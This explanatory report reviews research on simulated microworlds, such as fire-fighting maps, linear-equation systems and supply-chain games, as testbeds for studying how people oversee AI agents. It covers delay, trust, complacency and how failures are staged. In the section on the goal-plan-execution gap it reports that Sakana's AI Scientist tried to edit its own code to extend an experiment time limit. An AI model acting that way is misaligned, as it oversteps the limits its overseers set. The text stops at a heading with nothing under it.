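# Simulated microworlds as testbeds for human oversight of AI agents

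## What a microworld is and what it means to oversee an AI agent

A microworld is a computer simulation of a system that changes over time, partly in response to the user's decisions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have built microworlds of factories, small towns, epidemics and forest fires. A participant tries to keep the system in good order while the researchers vary the conditions and record the participant's actions. The method grew out of an interest in how well people control complicated systems that keep changing while they decide what to do.

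AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal instead of only giving answers. The companies that build and deploy them commonly rely on a person to watch the agent's work and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Researchers can't easily learn from everyday use how well people do this, because nobody knows beforehand which of the agent's actions will be wrong, and nobody can repeat the same events with a different screen or overseer. In a microworld with an agent inside it, researchers could choose when the agent fails and put many people in front of the same failure. It is still unclear whether such experiments would be valid and how much control they would give researchers.

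### Commanding a simulated fire crew

Firefighting is a common example. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* describes WINFIRE, a simulation in which the participant plays a fire commander who sends orders to several trucks and helicopters to protect small cities and the surrounding forest. C3Fire is a similar program that researchers often use with teams. In the version in *Complex Problem Solving in Teams*, the map is a grid of 40 by 40 squares with houses, gas tanks and several kinds of vegetation, which burn at different rates. Two people share two firefighting units, a tanker that refills them with water, and a unit that lays firebreaks. They can see every house on the map but can see the fire only where one of their units is close to it. The wind may turn during the run, which lasts at most fifteen minutes.

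Psychologists call what these participants do dynamic decision making. The usual definition comes from the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose 1992 wording Gonzalez (2025) still uses in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*. People make a series of interdependent decisions in real time, in a world that changes both by itself and because of what they do. In the forest, for example, a truck sent north is missing in the east a few minutes later, the fire spreads whether or not anyone gives an order, and an order that would have saved a village at minute four is useless at minute six. Ward Edwards, who wrote about dynamic decisions as early as 1962, said the theory was "so difficult and so much fun" (quoted in Dörner and Funke, 2017, *Complex Problem Solving*) because the environment changes while people are still collecting information about it.

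Much laboratory research on decisions instead used one-shot problems, in which the participant reads a description of some options, often with probabilities and payoffs, and picks one, ending the trial. In *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, Gonzalez calls these open-loop choices because no feedback follows them. In a dynamic task, the loop is closed because each outcome changes the situation for the next decision, and people learn from what happened last time. Gonzalez concludes that many years of one-shot research produced practically no concrete guidance for training people who deal with emergencies.

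### Between the laboratory and the field

Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, traces microworlds to two complaints. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent thought that existing theory could not explain how people manage buildings, equipment and manpower. In Germany, Dietrich Dörner and colleagues objected to standard laboratory puzzles, such as chess or the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver can see everything and nothing changes by itself. Field studies, by contrast, capture real decisions, but a researcher who follows a fire commander cannot repeat the fire under a different wind. Gonzalez notes that this leaves a set of particular cases from which it is hard to draw general predictions.

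Brehmer and Dörner (1993) wanted to solve this dilemma in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*. In their subtitle, they likened laboratory work to "narrow straits" and field research to a "deep blue sea", and proposed to escape both. A simulation could bring some of the field's complexity into the laboratory, where the researcher still sets the starting conditions. They distinguished three lines of research that use microworlds: individual differences, case studies and experiments.

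Work on individual differences looks for traits shared by people who do well. The best-known study used Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, in which students served as mayor for ten simulated years. Dörner's group reported that intelligence tests did not predict success, but that staying calm and switching easily between analytic and more holistic thinking did. Part of the Lohhausen evidence is weaker than it looks because the team measured self-confidence and a sense of control after the task. Joachim Funke later found that answers to such a control questionnaire correlate much more strongly with performance when people fill it in afterwards, and Buchner concludes that people were probably remembering that they had done well.

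A case study follows individuals closely to see how they gain or lose control. In a later project with a similar approach, Dörner and Dominik Güss observed people running a chocolate company, governing a semi-nomadic tribe and fighting fires in WINFIRE. Gonzalez reports that they listed 24 errors from these observations and grouped them by the step at which people make them, from identifying the problem to evaluating the outcome.

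Experiments change one thing and hold the rest constant. In one that Buchner describes, Hesse, Spies and Lüer asked participants to contain an epidemic in a small town. One group believed the disease was smallpox and the other believed it was influenza, but both used the same simulation. The smallpox group took more time and contained the disease better. A field study could not have kept two epidemics identical and changed only the name. Research on oversight depends mainly on experiments of this kind, because the question is usually whether a change in the agent, or in what the overseer sees of it, affects what the overseer catches.

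Brehmer and Dörner were confident that the new method would bridge the gap between laboratory and field. Dörner later qualified this, writing with Funke that the conclusion was optimistic and does not hold for all simulated scenarios. They use the psychologist Wayne Gray's scheme, in which simulations differ in tractability (how little training people need to use one), correspondence (how many aspects of one particular real task it reproduces) and engagement (how seriously participants take it). The original claim is still made. *The analysis of collective orientation and process feedback*, which reports an experiment with 284 students, lists bridging laboratory and field as a merit of C3Fire. *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* is more guarded and accepts "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism".

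Microworlds also give researchers less control than ordinary experiments do. Two people who start with the same simulated fire soon face different fires because their decisions change how it develops. Zotov (2012), in *IPME model of dynamic decision-making in C3Fire platform*, points out that measures such as accuracy or time to finish are then less directly related to the participant's decisions than in an ordinary experiment. Researchers also lack a model of the best possible play to compare with what people did. Adding an AI agent reduces control further because its actions also change the course of events.

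### From controlling a system to overseeing an agent

In the same 1992 paper, *Dynamic decision making*, Brehmer took four necessary conditions for controlling a system from control theory, the engineering theory of keeping a system in a desired state. There must be a goal, and the person must be able to observe the system's state, be able to act on it, and have a model of the system, meaning some idea of how it will behave and respond.

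For the fire commander, the goal is to save the houses and as much forest as possible, two aims that may conflict. Observation depends on where the units are, and action depends on how many there are and how much water they carry. The model is the commander's understanding of how fast fire spreads through each kind of vegetation in a given wind. Elg (1996), in *An approach for understanding learning and decision making in complex dynamic systems*, cites Brehmer's 1992 paper for the view that a correct model is the single most important component of a correct decision. Microworlds are useful in large part because an experimenter can weaken these conditions one at a time, for example by hiding more of the fire or taking away a truck.

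Human oversight of an AI agent means watching and judging what it does, and correcting or stopping it when necessary. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight has four components: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button does not help an overseer who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided means of intervention and sometimes of control. They gave less attention to knowledge and observation, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent did.

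The two lists partly overlap. Both include observation. Brehmer's ability to act corresponds to control, although Passi and Singh mainly mean limits on another actor: which tools the agent may use, which data it may reach, and which steps need the user's consent. In place of a model, Passi and Singh list knowledge. Brehmer's commander needs a model of the fire, while Passi and Singh ask for a realistic picture of the agent and how it tends to fail. An overseer in the forest would need both, since nobody can tell that an agent has sent a truck to the wrong place without some idea of where the fire is going. Timely intervention has no counterpart among Brehmer's conditions, probably because the definition of the task already includes time pressure. Passi and Singh's components don't include the goal, which appears earlier in their account as the thing the user hands over.

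Someone who gives an agent a goal delegates both the action and the judgement about how to reach the goal, which Passi and Singh call discretion. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent may misread the goal, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

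Suppose that an agent now commands the fire crews. The participant tells it to protect the houses, watches its orders appear on the map, and can veto an order or take over. The agent sends both fire trucks to the northern edge of the forest, and the wind turns towards a village in the east. In the classic task, the participant controls the crews directly and would have to notice the wind and move a truck. The overseer works through an agent that makes its own errors, and so has to notice the wind, realise that the agent has not allowed for it, consider whether the agent might have a good reason for its orders (one truck may be out of water), and step in before the village burns.

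Inaction is also harder to interpret when a person oversees an agent. A commander who gives no orders lets the forest burn, but an overseer who gives none may have stopped paying attention or may have correctly judged that the agent is doing well. A saved village is weak evidence of good oversight if the agent would have saved it alone. For the same reason, the older findings cannot be assumed to apply to oversight. For example, they show that people cope badly with delayed feedback when they hold the controls, but not whether those people would spot the same mistake in an agent's orders.

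An overseer may also have far more to observe. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An overseer checking the answer would have had to read the equivalent of a research paper. The map in C3Fire takes much less effort to read, and a microworld that shows the agent's work only as trucks moving on a map may make observation look easier than it is.

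### What counts as a microworld

Researchers use the word "microworld" loosely. This report applies it to any task whose state changes over time, whose later states are affected by the participant's decisions, and whose workings the participant cannot fully see. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, gives connectivity and dynamics as the main features of such systems. Dörner and Funke give a longer list that includes the number of variables and conflicts between goals. Size is a poor criterion because microworlds range from about 20 variables (the simulated company Tailorshop) to over 2,000 (Lohhausen), and nobody has identified the point at which a simple system becomes complex. The definition also leaves out Brehmer's requirement of real time, because Gonzalez counts some tasks without time limits as dynamic.

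A questionnaire that asks people how they would supervise an agent is not a microworld, because it contains no system whose state could change. Questionnaires are still useful before, during and after a run, though the Lohhausen results suggest using them with caution. One-off judgement tasks, in which the participant approves or refuses a single proposed action such as deleting a folder, come closer. A series of these tasks is still a set of separate judgements unless refusing one action changes what the agent attempts next. Separate judgements can measure whether people recognise an error, but not whether they recognise it in time or how they recover after blocking an action that was right.

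A full-scope simulator is a replica of a real control room, driven by a detailed model of the plant, in which professionals train and take tests. It meets all three criteria but copies more than a microworld does. Zotov describes a microworld as an abstraction that keeps the features important to decisions without replicating the real environment, whereas a full-scope simulator replicates the environment as well. In Gray's terms, a full-scope simulator has high correspondence and low tractability, because a newcomer would need long training to do much with it. The difference is one of degree, and a simplified power plant simulation with a handful of gauges, which a student can learn in an hour, is a microworld.

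A simulated coding session meets the criteria for a microworld if the agent keeps working and responds to the overseer. Program files change only when somebody edits them, but for the overseer, the agent's edits supply the change that the first criterion requires. Files and plans change while the overseer is reading, an early correction redirects later steps, and much of what led the agent to a given edit is hidden from the overseer. Reviewing a finished set of code changes does not meet the criteria, because the work is over before the reviewer's first decision, which leaves only a one-off judgement.

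## How the simulated system behaves

Every microworld contains a rule that turns the current state and the participant's decisions into the next state. Researchers have mostly written this rule as a small set of linear equations, as stocks that fill and drain, or as a map on which fires spread and people move in real time. The choice affects how much the experimenter knows for certain about a run. In an oversight experiment, it also affects how precisely the experimenter can determine how much harm an agent's error did and how much the overseer prevented.

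### Linear equations

Joachim Funke turned to equations because researchers found it hard to learn from the early microworlds. In *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* (1992), he complained that ten years of research had produced no stable phenomena beyond general observations about how thinking breaks down under too much information. Most of the systems had no known best solution. They also put people in charge immediately, which mixed up learning how a system works with using that knowledge.

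Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, describes a program that gives every system the same form:

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + B·x(t)

Here x stands for the quantities that the participant sets, y stands for the quantities that respond, and A and B are tables of weights that the experimenter chooses. One such system is SINUS, a distant planet with six invented kinds of creature. Each week the participant sets the numbers of Olschen, Mukern and Raskeln, and tries to bring the Gaseln, Schmorken and Sisen to given targets. In the standard setting, the rules are:

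- Gaseln next week = Gaseln + 10 × Olschen
- Schmorken next week = Schmorken + 3 × Raskeln + 0.2 × Sisen
- Sisen next week = 0.9 × Sisen + 2 × Mukern + 0.5 × Raskeln

The participant sees the numbers but not the rules that produce them. The weight of 0.9 means that the Sisen shrink by a tenth every week if nobody does anything. Funke calls such change without intervention *Eigendynamik*. The weight of 0.2 represents a side effect, in which one responding quantity influences another.

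The experimenter knows the true state every week and can calculate the best response. Suppose there are 900 Schmorken and 300 Sisen, and the targets are 900 and 320. Setting the Raskeln to −20 (the program accepts negative numbers) cancels the side effect, and 30 Mukern then bring the Sisen to 320. Someone who knew the equations would hit both targets in one week. If an agent chose 12 Mukern instead, the Sisen would end the week at 284, and the experimenter could attribute the shortfall of exactly 36 Sisen to that error.

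Funke used SINUS to test what makes a system hard to control, changing one weight at a time with eight people in each condition. Control was scored by distance from the targets, so lower was better. The average score was 3.86 with no variables that changed by themselves, 3.70 with one and 5.18 with two. People drew the causal links about equally well in all three conditions, so they seemed to understand the harder system even though they controlled it less well. In a separate experiment, the average score was 2.39 with no side effects, 2.86 with one and 4.72 with two. The groups were small, and Funke accepted results at the 10 percent significance level, where psychologists usually require 5 percent, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

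Another experiment is closer to oversight. Half of 32 students explored SINUS by intervening in it, while each of the others only watched the data from one of these students. When both groups later had to reach a target, the watchers controlled the system less well, although they seemed to know slightly more about its structure. Students who had to predict the next state while exploring also learned more about the structure than those who did not. An overseer watching an agent is in much the same position as the watchers and might understand the system fairly well but still control it badly after taking over. The result is only suggestive because there were eight students per condition, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with an agent in place of the student who intervenes.

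### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the beer in a warehouse, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. In many jobs, people can change a stock only through its flows and only after a delay. The Beer Distribution Game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management students, puts four players in a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above. The beer arrives several weeks later, or later still if the supplier has run out. Each player pays 50 cents a week for every case in the warehouse and a dollar a week for every case owed to a customer. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much the public buys.

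In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989), Sterman disturbed this chain only once, by raising customer demand from four cases a week to eight in week 5. Orders still rose and fell in waves of about 21 weeks, and the waves grew along the chain until factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases. Of the 48 games on record, Sterman kept the 11 with reliable bookkeeping, which had 44 players. On average, a team's costs were ten times the benchmark.

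The experimenter sets the delays, costs and demand, and can calculate the stock in every warehouse and every order in transit. The lowest achievable cost is unknown because the equations are too numerous and nonlinear to solve. Sterman instead chose a plausible ordering rule and used a computer to find the version with the lowest cost. A better rule might cost even less, so the teams may have been further from the optimum than the tenfold gap suggests.

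In simplified form, the rule is:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The supply line is the beer that a player has ordered but not yet received. The number α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. Both were 1 in the version of the rule with the lowest costs. When Sterman fitted the rule to what people did, β averaged only 0.34, and five of the 44 players had a value above two-thirds. Most players tended to order more beer to cover a shortfall even when they had already ordered beer to cover it. One factory manager, who ignored the supply line completely, raised orders to 50 cases a week and later had 69 in stock. Another, who counted all of it, placed orders that varied less than the orders coming in.

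After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had bought. Most drew large waves and blamed customers for the players' poor results. Someone overseeing an agent could make a similar mistake by blaming the agent for swings that the overseer's corrections had caused.

Uncertainty about demand does not fully explain the swings. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that they persisted when every player knew the distribution of demand. The weakness is not fixed, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with repeated practice. The evidence about delay is less direct than it appears, because Sterman had no comparison group with shorter delays and inferred from the fitted rule that players neglected the supply line. Paich and Sterman (1993), in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, later criticised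 earlier studies in general for often failing to vary the strength of the feedback and for leaving people no room to learn.

### Maps in real time

The fire-fighting simulations belong to a third family, in which the state is a map that keeps changing whether or not the participant acts. In *Oh no, the forest is burning!*, Smith, Hermida and Güss (2022) gave students in four countries a version of WINFIRE in which 15 fires break out over 11 minutes. The participant has 12 units to send out, and the map updates every six seconds. The score is the share of the forest that survives. The outbreaks are programmed, so every participant faces the same outbreaks at the same times.

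In *Minimap*, Nguyen and Gonzalez present a search-and-rescue game that runs in a web browser. The player moves through a damaged building, a grid of 93 by 50 squares, and has five minutes to find 34 victims. Ten of them are badly injured and worth more points, but they take longer to rescue, and they die before the time is up. A researcher can change the map, when victims die, how much of the building the player sees, and the delay, in milliseconds, before a rescue or door opening takes effect.

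Nguyen and Gonzalez had 195 people play eight rounds online. Players who could see only the squares around them rescued 39 percent of the victims on average, while those who could also see the walls and doors of the whole building rescued 56 percent. The gap widened with practice. Complexity had a smaller effect, with the share of victims rescued falling from 51 to 45 percent when the researchers blocked four passages instead of two and spread the badly injured victims over nine rooms instead of seven. This doesn't show that visibility generally matters more than complexity, because a building with ten blocked passages might have produced a different result. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a literature review, found that most of the factors related to task complexity had significant effects on performance.

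In a map-based microworld, the program stores the true state of every square, but the best possible result is usually unknown. The share of victims rescued, for example, does not show how close a rescuer came to the best result possible in five minutes. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, avoided this problem in NEWFIRE, a fire-fighting program with a map of 18 by 18 squares. They ended each fire as soon as the participant had given the first orders. The program could then calculate which one or two units should have gone where, allowing 2.5 seconds for each mouse command. But this meant they could not see how the 46 students would have recovered from a wrong decision. That is a considerable limitation for studying oversight, because a late or clumsy recovery may do more damage than the original mistake.

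### What delay does to control

Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. Dead time is the interval between a decision and the start of the system's response. A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect, such as a truck's journey to the fire. An information delay is the interval between an effect and when the decision maker learns of it. All three can occur when a person oversees an agent. The agent may finish its current step before it obeys an order to stop, a repair takes time, and the report that shows whether the repair worked may arrive late.

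Funke cites experiments on task complexity and feedback delay, published by Brehmer and Allard in 1991, for the finding that people solved problems less well when there was a delay. The kind of delay seems to matter. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* reports that participants in earlier fire-fighting experiments coped with time constants by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. A possible reason is that people can watch a truck travel across the map but have to infer the other delays.

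Even the success with travel times was rather crude. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students nearby fires that needed one unit and distant fires that needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, although correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to four. The students had apparently learned to send plenty of help but had not learned how large a fire would be when the help arrived.

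An experiment outside fire-fighting gives a clearer idea of how large the effect of delay can be. Größler and Strohhecker's *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments* describes a simulation by Moxnes and Jensen in which high-school students decided how much alcohol to drink to reach a blood level of 0.8 grams per litre. They overshot the target by 21 percent on average when the stomach delayed absorption by four minutes, and by 86 percent when the delay was 22 minutes.

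A small calculation shows why this happens even to someone who reacts in a consistent and apparently sensible way. Suppose that an agent runs a warehouse and the stock is 100 cases above its target. Every day the overseer looks at the latest report and has the agent remove half of the surplus it shows. If e(t) is the surplus on day t and the reports are d days old, then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5·e(t−d)

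The surplus had been 100 cases for some time before the overseer stepped in. The table gives the surplus in cases, rounded to one decimal place, with shortages shown as negative numbers.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reports (d = 0) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two days old (d = 2) | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −75 | −75 | −50 | −12.5 | 25 | 50 |
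| Three days old (d = 3) | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −100 | −125 | −125 | −100 | −50 | 12.5 |

With current reports, the surplus halves every day. With reports that are two days old, the surplus is gone by day 2, but that day's report still shows 100 cases, so the agent removes another 50. The shortage reaches 75 before the overseer sees any of it. The stock then swings back to a surplus of about 56, and the swings slowly die out. With reports that are three days old, the system is unstable, even though the overseer follows the same rule. A shortage of 125 is followed by a surplus of 150 and then a shortage of 178, and the swings keep growing. The equation also covers dead time, in which the report is current but each correction takes effect d days late.

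The overseer can reduce the overshoot by correcting less at a time, but the original surplus then lasts longer. Alternatively, the overseer can keep track of corrections that the reports do not yet show. On day 1, the two-day-old report shows a surplus of 100, but the overseer knows that 50 cases have gone since then, so the true surplus is 50 and the overseer should remove 25. In Sterman's terms, this overseer has a β of 1, and the stock behaves as if there were no delay.

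The second method is harder with a real agent because the agent also acts without being told. It may have already begun to cut orders in response to the surplus, so the overseer's correction would add to the agent's own. With several agents, the overseer would also have to work out whose earlier action had caused a late result. A screen that showed the age of each report and the actions the agent had already started would do most of this tracking for the overseer. An experimenter could test such a screen by keeping the delay the same and comparing results with and without the list of pending actions.

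Training may help too. *Training under Imposed Communication Delays Benefits Performance Effectiveness of Distributed Teams* reports on pairs of students who fought simulated fires while their messages to each other arrived two to six seconds late. Pairs who practised with delays of four or six seconds improved, and also did well in a final trial with a new four-second delay. Pairs who practised with a two-second delay remained mediocre. If the same is true of overseers, training them on a simulator with unrealistically prompt reports may be a mistake.

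### Where the simulation misleads

Some critics think results like these come from the artificial method. Researchers on naturalistic decision making, who mostly study experienced people at work, argue that people handle such problems well in everyday settings. Größler and Strohhecker tested this with a real funnel and a real glass. They asked 71 students to pour water through the funnel up to a mark, as quickly and accurately as possible, with all the water in plain view. On average, the students did no better than people in comparable tasks on paper or on a computer. But their individual results did not match their scores on a paper test of similar problems, so doing well in one form of the task is weak evidence that the same person would do well in another.

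A related danger is that a finding may depend on some minor feature of one simulation. Funke warned that when every laboratory uses its own microworld, it becomes unclear whether a result comes from what the experimenter varied or from the peculiarities of the task. Brehmer and Nählinder ran into this themselves. They had left 40 seconds between the start of a scenario and the first fire, and the students used the time to move almost all their units into better positions. That largely removed the difference between near and distant fires that the experiment was about, and the researchers had to run a second experiment in which nobody could move early. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, found that performance in a microworld called Tardast had been held back partly by its feedback score. People did better when the score responded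 to recent local changes than when it summed up the overall outcome. Anyone who had used only the original score would have underestimated the operators. (Whether such scores are reliable from one session to the next is a further problem.)

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same people depending on which microworld they use. Smith and colleagues also used Coldstore, in which participants turn a wheel to keep a supermarket's cold store at four degrees and the temperature responds after a delay. They found some of the cultural differences they had predicted in how people moved from one step of problem solving to the next, but only in Coldstore and not in WINFIRE.

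Cover stories raise another difficulty because people bring their own beliefs to them. The participants who worked harder against "smallpox" than against "influenza" were reacting to the name. Funke's invented creatures, the Schmorken, avoid this problem because people have no prior beliefs about them. In oversight, though, some of these beliefs are part of what researchers want to study. People probably watch an "AI agent" differently from an "autopilot", and an overseer at work knows a good deal about the files or warehouses involved. Removing all of this makes the measurement cleaner but the situation less relevant. It may be better to keep a realistic story and vary the agent's name between groups, so that researchers can measure the name's effect.

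The most serious problem for oversight is that a system simple enough to analyse may contain few surprises. Funke acknowledges that his formal systems cannot produce certain well-known effects, such as chaos, and that they become unwieldy for the researcher beyond 20 or 30 variables. Anyone who knows the equations of SINUS can also repair any mistake within a week, because the right inputs lead from every state to every target. An overseer who steps in late therefore loses only the weeks since the mistake. Timing matters far more when the damage is permanent, as with a burned village or a deleted database. A study that used only linear equations could find that late intervention is nearly as good as early intervention simply because of the equations it used.

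Fire maps include irreversible losses, but researchers decide what can happen on them. A fire in WINFIRE can start only where the program allows, and an agent in such a simulation cannot find a route to its goal that the software does not permit. Companies want a person to watch an agent partly because it may do something nobody expected. Microworlds are better suited to testing whether overseers catch known kinds of errors, and how delay or visibility affects whether they do. Running the same faulty agent in both an equation system and a fire map would at least show whether a result depends on how the microworld was built.

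## Adding an automated assistant that can fail

Participants in a microworld go from controlling it directly to supervising when a program takes over part of their work and sometimes does it badly. Researchers have to invent the program's failures and decide how often they happen, when the first one happens, what participants see of them in training, and who makes the final decision. Psychologists have run such experiments for more than thirty years, mostly with automation that follows fixed rules. Researchers face the same choices with an AI agent, although its failures may look quite different.

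An assistant can either advise or act. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied an adviser in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruiting 128 people online to steer a ship among six others, one of which was hunting or shadowing them. In earlier studies, people without help had identified that ship and its behaviour about half the time. A program that highlighted the likeliest ship made participants faster and more accurate, though still less accurate than they could have been. Explaining the highlighting made little difference. Participants who ignore this kind of adviser still control their ship directly, but if an agent is steering, ignoring it lets it carry on.

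### Taking back control

When automation acts by itself, the person has to decide when to take over. Lee and Moray studied this decision in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They introduced faults, asked operators how much they trusted the controllers, and analysed how the operators' choice of control changed. They explained that choice by the operators' trust in the controllers and confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand.

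*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments with a plant of this kind, in which operators rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. In their 1994 article of the same name, Lee and Moray concluded that people generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

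Suppose two overseers notice the same mistake by an agent, and each one's trust in it falls from 8 to 5 on a ten-point scale. The overseer who rates their own ability at 6 takes over, while the one who rates theirs at 3 leaves the agent in charge. If researchers recorded only takeovers, they would count the second overseer as having missed the mistake. They can avoid this by giving participants a separate way to report errors, such as a button that flags a mistake without changing who is in control.

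Lee and Moray also used time-series analysis to describe how trust changes, in what they called a trust transfer function. The general idea is that trust depends on recent events and on its own earlier level, so it takes time to recover from a fault. A simple version, with invented numbers, would be:

g(t) = 0.6·g(t−1) + 2·f(t)

Here g(t) is how far trust lies below its usual level after run t, and f(t) is 1 if the run contained a fault and 0 otherwise. After a run with a single fault, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points below after the next three runs. If every run contains a fault, the gap grows towards 5 points. An experimenter who places a second failure one run after the first is therefore testing people who are still suspicious and may catch it for that reason alone.

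The details of how trust develops are less certain. Muir and Moray (1996) reported that, in another pasteurisation experiment, trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust.

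### How often the automation fails

The best-known experiment on reliability used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simulated cockpit tasks that people do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these, with 24 adults.

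Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that moved out of range. These malfunctions happened 16 times every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and press a key. If they didn't, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

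For some participants, the program's reliability stayed the same throughout, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) or 9 of them (56.25 percent). For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, the researchers turned the program off without warning for the last 20 minutes.

People who worked with changing reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the program missed. Those who worked with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant in every ten-minute block except the first. The constant-reliability group improved after the program shut down but did not catch up. The two groups did equally well at steering and fuel management, so the more watchful group had not neglected its other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues called the weaker monitoring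 "complacency". They suggested that people had formed an early opinion of the program and stopped questioning it because its behaviour didn't change.

The level of reliability seemed to matter less than whether it stayed constant. People whose program missed seven malfunctions in each block did not do significantly better than those whose program missed two. This is weak evidence that the level makes no difference, because the groups were small and the lower level was still a fairly extreme case. But the result makes it unlikely that the group with changing reliability did better merely because it had more failures to practise on.

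The other experiment in the 1993 article suggests a limit to complacency. People who had only the gauges to watch caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A study that gives overseers nothing else to do may therefore overestimate how well they would monitor an agent in their jobs, because people often use agents to free themselves for other tasks.

Researchers also have to choose the base rate of failures, or the share of the automation's actions that are wrong. At 87.5 percent reliability, the base rate was 12.5 percent, with two failures per block, so a participant's score in any block could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Rarer failures would be more like those of much real automation, but measurement would take longer. If the program missed one malfunction in a thousand, a participant would wait more than ten hours on average for one failure.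 Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at reliabilities between 99 and 100 percent, but they did not test reliabilities that high.

### The first failure

Once a participant has seen an agent send fire trucks the wrong way, they will watch its next order differently. A study of how people respond when an agent that has always worked first fails therefore gets only one useful observation from each participant.

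Small experiments are very imprecise because each person can provide only one first failure. Suppose that half of all overseers would catch the first failure. In a group of 12, anywhere from three to nine people might easily catch it by chance. An experimenter would need about 90 people with each version of the screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Showing every person ten failures would require far fewer people, but the last nine wouldn't measure how well people catch a first failure.

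*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) shows how difficult it is to isolate the first failure. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an autopilot steer a drone around 67 groups of obstacles and had to press a button if the drone was about to hit one. The autopilot made 27 errors in one condition and only five in the other. Every participant saw the same five errors, on trials 24, 40, 56, 62 and 64. The groups of obstacles were about 45 seconds apart, so the first of these errors came roughly 18 minutes into the session.

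Each of the 16 participants did both conditions, on separate days and in varying order. This design uses a small sample efficiently, but some participants had already seen the autopilot fail 27 times before they used the more reliable version, so its failure on trial 24 was not the first they had seen. Comparing only people who started with the more reliable autopilot would solve this problem but leave very few participants.

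The timing of a failure also matters. Gouraud and colleagues interrupted people about every two minutes to ask what they had been thinking about. The share of answers describing thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30 percent in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability made no significant difference to these thoughts. Identical failures therefore reach people in different states of mind depending on whether they happen early or late. An experiment that compares two kinds of error should have each occur early for some participants and late for others.

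### Failures in training

Overseers could first see an automated assistant fail during training, where the failure does no harm. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The participant has to keep the cabin air, including its oxygen and pressure, within safe limits. When something breaks, an automated aid names the fault and suggests a repair. The participant can follow the advice immediately or first check the readings that would confirm or contradict it.

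During training, some of the 24 participants received wrong advice from the aid, while the rest were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information people looked at before they accepted a diagnosis. This measure is useful because it reveals careless checking even on the many occasions when the aid was right, which a count of caught errors would miss.

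People who had experienced failures checked more, but they still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though some people who checked too little did not follow it.

The result means that, in an oversight experiment, warning people that the agent can fail is not equivalent to letting them experience a failure. Two laboratories could test the same agent and screen and get different results because only one included a faulty run in its practice session. It is less clear whether this experience helps people catch other kinds of failure. An overseer who has learned to check diagnoses of a leaking valve may not think to check whether the agent used the right data. An experimenter can find out only by testing people on a kind of failure they did not meet in training.

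### Who makes the decision

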